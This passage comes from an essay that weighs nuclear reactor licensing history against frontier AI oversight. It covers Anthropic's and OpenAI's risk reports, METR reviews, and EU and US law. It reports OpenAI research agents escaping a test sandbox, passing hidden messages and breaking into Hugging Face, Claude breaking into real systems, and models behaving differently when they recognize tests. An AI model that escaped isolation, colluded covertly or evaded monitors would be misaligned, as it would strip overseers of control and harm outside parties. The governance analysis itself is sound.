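5. If a model did act on misalignment of the known or occasional kind, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

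Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model has hidden misalignment that affects everything it does. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third claim, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist.

The company bases that claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately designed harmful training, the way it trained these models, and direct tests of their alignment. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each reason alone, and "very unlikely" based on all four together.

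Several moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case, but only if they do not share a weakness. If models recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks, its tests of these models and its good experience with earlier ones could both be misleading. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its argument. It also acknowledges that models' abilities and propensities might change suddenly as they get larger.

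METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

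The agreement on "low" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. If a developer argues that a model is safe because it can't do enough harm, the developer has to make that argument again for each more capable model, and at some point the argument will fail. Anthropic had already raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since February.

A second METR review suggests that the models were close to such a point in at least one area. Anthropic watches for models that could automate AI research, because they might speed up the development of their successors. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the same section of the previous report did not adequately support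 its conclusion.

These reviewers worked under restrictions. For the October review, they saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic asked only for minor changes, and METR kept its conclusions. METR had much more access for a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

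Protecting that is reasonable, but readers then have to rely on METR's account of much of what the evidence showed. In its October announcement "An update on independent evaluators," Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of employees and gave up its veto over their reports, but kept a right to limited redactions. The METR staff can publish a disagreement but cannot stop a release.

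### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI research model escaped from a cybersecurity test, an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot." The fullest press account is *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for one another in an internal service for storing software components. They used the same service to reach the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

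OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that this pause had lasted two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI said it would now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It had also expanded its automated monitoring, which used about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that the unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment."

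A second incident tested these measures on September 20. An agent in training exploited a fault in the internet address lookup system and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the run. In August it had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes, so the response appears to have been much slower than its procedure required.

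OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it found the cause. It now trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. A central control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and output also stops if that system fails.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a process in which a model passes through three stages, with a review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

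| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for everyday work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI relies on isolation in the first stage because it believes alignment alone cannot yet be trusted to prevent harm. Research can also involve unusually large teams of agents, including 10,000 in one attempt on a famous problem in fluid flow. But a model in the second stage can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so isolation no longer protects much and OpenAI has to rely more on alignment.

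The review between those stages is therefore important. Before the review, staff test whether the model evades security restrictions. They also replay records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Both are propensity tests, with the weaknesses that the British incident exposed. OpenAI also uses classifiers, and it monitors everything a frontier model does inside the company, which gives it a chance to catch what the tests miss.

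OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September it proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior emerges at each level of capability.

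All these pauses and reviews were OpenAI's own decisions. The company also decided in September that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, that means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating triggered stronger safeguards but did not forbid release. Outside groups are starting to check such judgments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as four that will work inside the company.

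### What law and government require

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to outside control. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk. Most large developers do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice, under which they write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model around the time of its release. The office does not have to approve the report. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, impose fines and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

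California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours for reporting incidents.

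Congress could override these state laws. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that a leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would be better than no bill, given how much state law it would displace.

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump, agreeing to hire outside auditors.

None of these arrangements requires an outside body's approval before release:

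| Arrangement | Who decides on release or safeguards | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards and risk reports | Anthropic | METR can publish its disagreement, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews | OpenAI | Embedded assessors can publish their findings, subject to redactions |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer | The Commission can investigate, fine, or restrict a model |
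| California's law | The developer | The state can seek penalties if a developer breaks the rules |
| White House accord | The developer | Auditors that the developer hires can check its controls |

Most of the legal duties also concern models that a company has released. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which maps the company's practices to the Californian and European rules, covers models used only inside the company "in some cases," where a model might get around human oversight. California also requires companies to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But OpenAI's July and September incidents both happened during research, before any release decision. The main outside study of such risks so far, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, was a pilot that depended on the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

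## What carries over from reactors to AI, and what does not

The Ravenswood and Bodega Bay reactors did not win approval because nobody could show that a key protection would work. The AEC heard similar doubts about the breeder near Detroit and every large water-cooled plant but licensed them anyway. The cases differ in what the doubts were about.

| Case | Main doubt | What it applied to | Result |
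|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit breeder, 1956 | Whether a melted core could break the containment | The reactor type, near two cities | Permit |
| Ravenswood, 1962–64 | Whether almost nothing would leak | The site | Company withdrew |
| Bodega Bay, 1962–64 | Whether the building could survive sliding ground | The site | Company withdrew |
| Indian Point 2, 1966 | Whether the containment could hold a melted core | Every large plant | Permit, with more emergency cooling |
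| Emergency cooling, 1971–73 | Whether the water would reach the core | Every plant of the same general type | New rules, and licensing continued |

Doubts about a site ended a project, while doubts about the technology led to extra equipment, research or new rules. Consolidated Edison and PG&E could get their electricity elsewhere. But if the AEC had refused Indian Point 2 because a melted core might break its containment, it would have had to refuse every other large plant too. This may explain the difference, though five cases can't prove it, especially since Ravenswood and Bodega Bay also met strong local opposition. The pattern still matters for AI because doubts about alignment are doubts about the technology. A developer can't answer them by choosing a better site, and a regulator who treated them as grounds for refusal would have to refuse every leading developer.

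In these cases, margins worked well for quantities that engineers could calculate, such as decay heat or containment pressure. They did little to protect against connections that nobody had noticed, such as a loose liner that blocked the coolant near Detroit or the single pipe that fed two safety systems at Zion.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorts them into four groups, only one of which deals with domestic safety rules. Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a good reason to check the assumptions behind reactor licensing one at a time.

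### A worst case without an inventory

A reactor core holds a known amount of radioactive material. The Brookhaven scientists of 1957 could not say exactly how much harm a release would do, but they knew that no accident could release more than the core held. Nobody has a comparable upper limit for an AI model. The number of operations used to train a model does not measure how much harm it could do. California's law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, but these thresholds do not limit how large the harm could be.

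*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, explains that risk assessment in nuclear power and aerospace assumes analysts can specify and bound the ways a system might fail. General-purpose models in open-ended settings do not meet that condition. Anthropic examined specific pathways to catastrophe in its August risk report, and then had to argue separately that its list of pathways was sufficient. The AEC relied on the same kind of argument whenever it dismissed an accident as "incredible".

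Iodine-131 released from a reactor loses half its radioactivity in about eight days, but a stolen AI model works just as well a year later, and the thief can make the problem worse by copying it.

A defender of worst-case analysis could reply that reviewers should limit what a model can reach instead of what it can do. An agent with no network connection, no money and a fixed amount of computing power can directly damage only the machines it runs on, though it could still mislead people who read its output. Reviewers could calculate the worst case from those limits, much as the AEC calculated doses by assuming that the containment held. The calculation would have the same weakness, because the limits disappear if the isolation fails. But AI has one advantage over a reactor. A halted model produces no decay heat, so a developer that controls every copy can end the immediate hazard by stopping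 the computers.

### Layers that share a weakness

AI developers have adopted the term "defense in depth" from older industries. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use simple arithmetic to show what it depends on. Suppose a developer uses ten safety techniques, each of which fails one time in ten, and a disaster requires all ten to fail. If they fail independently, the chance is:

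(1/10)^10 = 1 in 10 billion

If ten AI safety techniques each have a 1 in 10 chance of failing and always fail together, the chance that all ten fail is still 1 in 10, so the other nine add nothing to the first. As with the reactor pumps, even a small shared weakness would cancel most of the benefit of combining them.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven general ways they could fail, such as a sudden jump in a model's capabilities or a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't measure how often real techniques fail together.

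They left out monitoring and other controls that limit harm from a badly aligned model, which provide the best case for independence. A limit on how fast data can leave a computer does not depend on whether training gave the model good aims. But some monitors share more with the models they watch. After discovering that its models had broken into real systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that a first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million records the scan flagged. Using Claude made a search of that size practical. But if related versions of Claude have the same blind spot, the reviewer might miss what the original model did wrong.

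Two pumps in a reactor might fail from one cause, but reactor engineers never had to deal with equipment that looked for ways around their protections. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, found a way out of their test in July. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) consider such adaptive adversaries a particular reason why conventional probabilistic analysis is impractical for language models. A measured failure rate may not hold once an adversary changes its approach.

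### From small models to large ones

In the 1960s the AEC licensed 1,000-megawatt plants after experience with plants of about 200. AI developers extrapolate too, and a test of hacking ability shows how this can go wrong. The test is an attack on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, collected these results:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
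|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The average number of steps rose fairly steadily, and someone tracking it could have predicted roughly 22. The number of full attacks was zero twice and then jumped suddenly. The last two models had the same average but quite different success rates, although ten attempts each are too few to be sure of the difference. So whether a result extends to the next model depends partly on what the testers measure, and the measure closest to real harm was harder to predict.

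The results also depend on how much computing the testers use. Anterola and colleagues report that performance improved by up to 59 percent when testers let a model process 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) instead of 10 million, with no sign of leveling off. An attacker who uses more computing than the testers did might therefore succeed with a model that had failed every task in testing.

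AI testers can run a finished model thousands of times before its release, whereas the AEC could not melt the core of a full-sized power station to see what would happen. Testers therefore need to extrapolate much less when they approve a release than when they approve a training run, because no finished model exists before training.

### Tests that a model can recognize

An AI model might behave differently because it is being tested, whereas a valve works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Reactor tests could still mislead, as those on the nine-inch core in Idaho did, but not because the equipment was reacting to being tested.

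Suppose a model breaks its rules in one of every 100 real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. In 10,000 tests, it will fail to recognize 1,000 and break its rules in about ten of those. The testers will report a rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the true rate.

A test might also exaggerate how badly a model would behave in ordinary work, because the model may attack a system more freely if it believes nothing real is at stake. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told during an outside partner's tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had in fact connected it to the internet, and it broke into real systems that belonged to other people.

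Developers can depend less on tests by studying ordinary use, where a model sees fewer signs of a test. This is the best defense of the premise, but the evidence comes too late to help decide whether to allow that use. Until testers can measure how often a model recognizes a test, they can't correct for it, and disputes like the one XenoSpectrum described between Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute will be hard to settle.

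### Reviewers who depend on the developer

Congress ended the AEC's conflict of duties by dividing the agency under a law that President Ford signed in October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The promotional and research work went to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

An AI developer has a stronger conflict of interest than the AEC did, because it earns money from the model it is judging. It also has fewer outside checks. From 1957 the ACRS had a legal right to review every power reactor, and the AEC had to publish the committee's advice. METR reviews only what Anthropic agrees to show it. Anthropic's August report also included a review by Claude of the company's misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors that people miss, but it is hardly an independent judge of whether Claude models are trustworthy.

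A reasonable defense of the arrangement is that private companies now have most of the expertise, whereas the government did in the 1950s. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two (Klyman and Piliero, 2024, *AI and the A-bomb*). A new agency would have to hire from the companies it regulated, as the AEC did when it borrowed McCullough from Monsanto. METR also showed in its May review that a reviewer without formal power can disagree in public. But an independent opinion protects the public only if somebody has to act on it. The ACRS put its doubts about the Detroit breeder in writing in 1956, and the commissioners issued the permit anyway.

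### Learning between generations

The reactor industry did not wait to learn from each generation either. The AEC approved dozens of larger plants before Oyster Creek began commercial operation. The AI industry moves even faster. In the hacking tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed no full attacks, while Mythos Preview, released two months later, completed six out of ten.

AI generations are shorter than reactor generations, so lessons come sooner, and a developer can correct a model on its own servers in far less time than the four years it took to restart the Detroit breeder. This speed helps with faults that somebody has noticed, but it helps less when outside review takes longer than the next step in development. METR's October review of misalignment assessed models as of July 15 and appeared about 14 weeks after that date.

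AI tests also stop being useful once models score near the maximum, whereas a regulator in 1966 could measure a larger reactor with the same instruments used on smaller ones. Anterola and colleagues excluded one common hacking test because models already scored about 93 percent on it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have also reached this point, which is part of why the company is less sure that the risk is low.

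If AI speeds up its own development, there will be even less time to learn. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted on this question had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what it meant.

### Four views of the right method

Gutfraind and Bier would use non-probabilistic methods for now, because summing frequencies and consequences is of little use when nobody can list the possible events. They offer a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from other fields, including safety margins, layered defenses and gradual release. In an earlier project to reduce false statements by a language model, engineers judged 15 percent of the strategies highly promising and new to them, and had already considered or used another 31 percent. This shows the catalogue can give engineers useful ideas, but not that it reduces serious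 risks. Gutfraind and Bier expect probabilistic methods to become more useful, and perhaps cheaper, as data accumulates.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, want to combine deterministic and probabilistic methods, as the NRC does. They found such a mixture in all five industries they studied: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. AI developers would show that the worst events cannot happen and estimate the likelihood of the rest, and regulators could compare the estimates with limits set in advance. Showing that an event cannot happen is harder for AI than for reactors. Engineers could calculate how a containment would respond to pressure because they had designed it from known materials. Developers produce a model by automatically adjusting billions of numbers, so they have no comparable design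 to calculate from. Touzet and colleagues accept this and call for research into AI systems that can be proven safe. The deterministic half of their proposal therefore depends on technology that does not yet exist for leading models.

They also warn against relying on safety cases alone, because people who set out to prove that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Teller's committee guarded against this by trying to think of a worse accident than the designers had considered.

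Others, such as the Future of Life Institute, want numerical limits. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that limits linked to measurable probabilities and harms would be easier to test and defend. Numerical limits would let outsiders see whether a developer had exceeded its own limit. But a developer could also produce whatever risk estimate it needed, as Hanauer believed General Electric had done with its "fake probabilities." The NRC did not adopt numerical safety goals until 1986, after 11 years of argument about WASH-1400, and even then it kept its older rules.

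Klyman and Piliero think the differences between nuclear technology and AI outweigh the similarities. AI has many more uses and developers, and people can download models only slightly behind the best. They suggest drawing on agreements about cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead. They mainly criticize the comparison with nuclear weapons, so much of their argument does not apply to reactor licensing. They even propose that companies assess a model's risks in a secure facility before releasing it, which is close to what Teller's committee asked of reactor designers.

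Some argue that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, while AI does not. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments had to negotiate that line and often disagreed about where it was. The siting rule's dose limits also came from judgment and bargaining as well as science.

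### Putting numbers on AI risk

Anterola and colleagues have tried to estimate the harm from one kind of misuse, cyberattacks. For each type of attacker, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

They do this with and without AI and take the difference. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a likely range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then assume that a model like Mythos Preview would increase the number of attacks and help less skilled attackers succeed more often.

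Their central result is that a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5 percent of what a public service would give them, in order to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. The implied harm from full public access is therefore:

$1 billion / 0.015 = about $67 billion a year

If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added harm falls to about $13 billion, still well above $1 billion. The conclusion about public access is therefore fairly robust to the large uncertainty about what cybercrime costs. But Anterola and colleagues chose most of the other inputs themselves, including the effect of AI on each type of attacker, and they call the result illustrative. The $1 billion comparison is also loose, because California's law applies that figure to a single incident and they apply it to a year's total.

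Their policy does not depend on the total, so it avoids the main mistake of the 1975 reactor summary. They propose that developers strengthen safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all, a rule that would stand even if the dollar estimate were wrong. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose any number. For automated research, they would watch for a jump in the rate of AI progress instead of estimating harm. None of this estimates the risk from misalignment, which Anthropic still rates in words such as "low."

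Other researchers use broad bands instead of exact figures. Touzet and colleagues describe one method that multiplies the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone then misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. With invented values of 1 in 2, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the result is 1 in 2,000, which an analyst would report only as a range.

All these methods need assumptions about which inputs rise and fall together. With n inputs there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five inputs have ten pairs and ten have 45. Jackson and colleagues say most current models treat the inputs as independent, usually without good reason. Rasmussen's team had the same problem with common-cause failures, but could at least trace the pipes and cables that connected two pumps.

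Many developers estimate marginal risk, the amount a model adds to some baseline, instead of total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose different baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. The choice of baseline can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If each release is 5 percent riskier than the last, every one may look acceptable, but the risk doubles after about 15 releases. For this reason, the NRC tells its reviewers to consider the cumulative effect of small changes.

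### A 1960s review of a training run

Suppose a developer asks a national licensing body for permission to train a model with 10^27 operations, ten times as many as its last model used. The reviewers work as the ACRS did in the 1960s.

The developer and the reviewers begin with the worst believable accident. The developer proposes one in which the model gets onto the internet during training, copies itself to outside computers and attacks other companies. The reviewers ask how much damage it could do. The developer can list every network connection, password and computer the model could reach from inside, but it can't put a limit on the damage after an escape. The reviewers can require stronger isolation, but they can't calculate how strong it needs to be.

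Next, the reviewers ask for the equivalent of a leak rate. Engineers can pump air into a finished containment and measure how much escapes. The developer can hire people, or use its best existing models, to try to break out of the training system. Even if they all fail, the new model might still get out, because it may be more capable than any of them. The reviewers also ask how quickly the developer would notice a leak. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August 2026, although it had happened in January.

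The reviewers then apply the single-failure rule by assuming that the monitoring system fails and asking whether the other protections would still prevent an escape. The developer can answer part of this with a drill in which it switches off the monitor and sends in a test attacker. It can also list which monitors use models from the same family. But if the reviewers assume instead that isolation has failed, the developer has to show that the new model's alignment would prevent harm, and that model does not exist yet.

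For scale, the reviewers borrow the procedure from Raleigh, where the staff added uranium in small amounts and predicted each result before adding more. They tell the developer to pause the training run at 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, test the model and compare the results with the developer's predictions. The developer can do this, and a result far from the prediction would be a good reason to stop the run. But the physicists in Raleigh knew that their plotted line would reach zero when the reactor could sustain a chain reaction. Nobody knows of a measurement that reaches a fixed value when a model becomes dangerous.

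Finally, the reviewers write the conditions. The Detroit permit required only "reasonable assurance" at a later date, so these reviewers set a condition that the developer could fail to meet. The developer must show, with 95 percent confidence, that the trained model breaks out of its assigned task less than once in 1,000 attempts. That would take about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. Running that many tests is easy, but the developer could not show that the model had failed to recognize them as tests.

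The reviewers would probably have to write, as the ACRS did in 1956, that they had "insufficient information" to give assurance. They could still permit the first 10 percent of the run in isolation, and refusing the next stage would waste less than refusing a finished reactor. If the run cost $1 billion in computing time and they stopped it at 20 percent, the developer would lose $200 million but could use the computers for something else. The developer would also lose time to its competitors, which could put as much pressure on the reviewers as an idle power plant would.

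An international body could relieve some of that pressure by applying the same stops to every developer. Governments would first have to agree to it, and Röhrlich points out that creating the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade after the Second World War. The new body's inspectors would also need to see technical details that companies and governments want to keep from one another. They could check chips and data centers more easily than software, which is why several of the proposals Hatz reviewed focus on hardware. Such checks might confirm that a developer had stopped at 20 percent, but not that the model was safe enough to continue.
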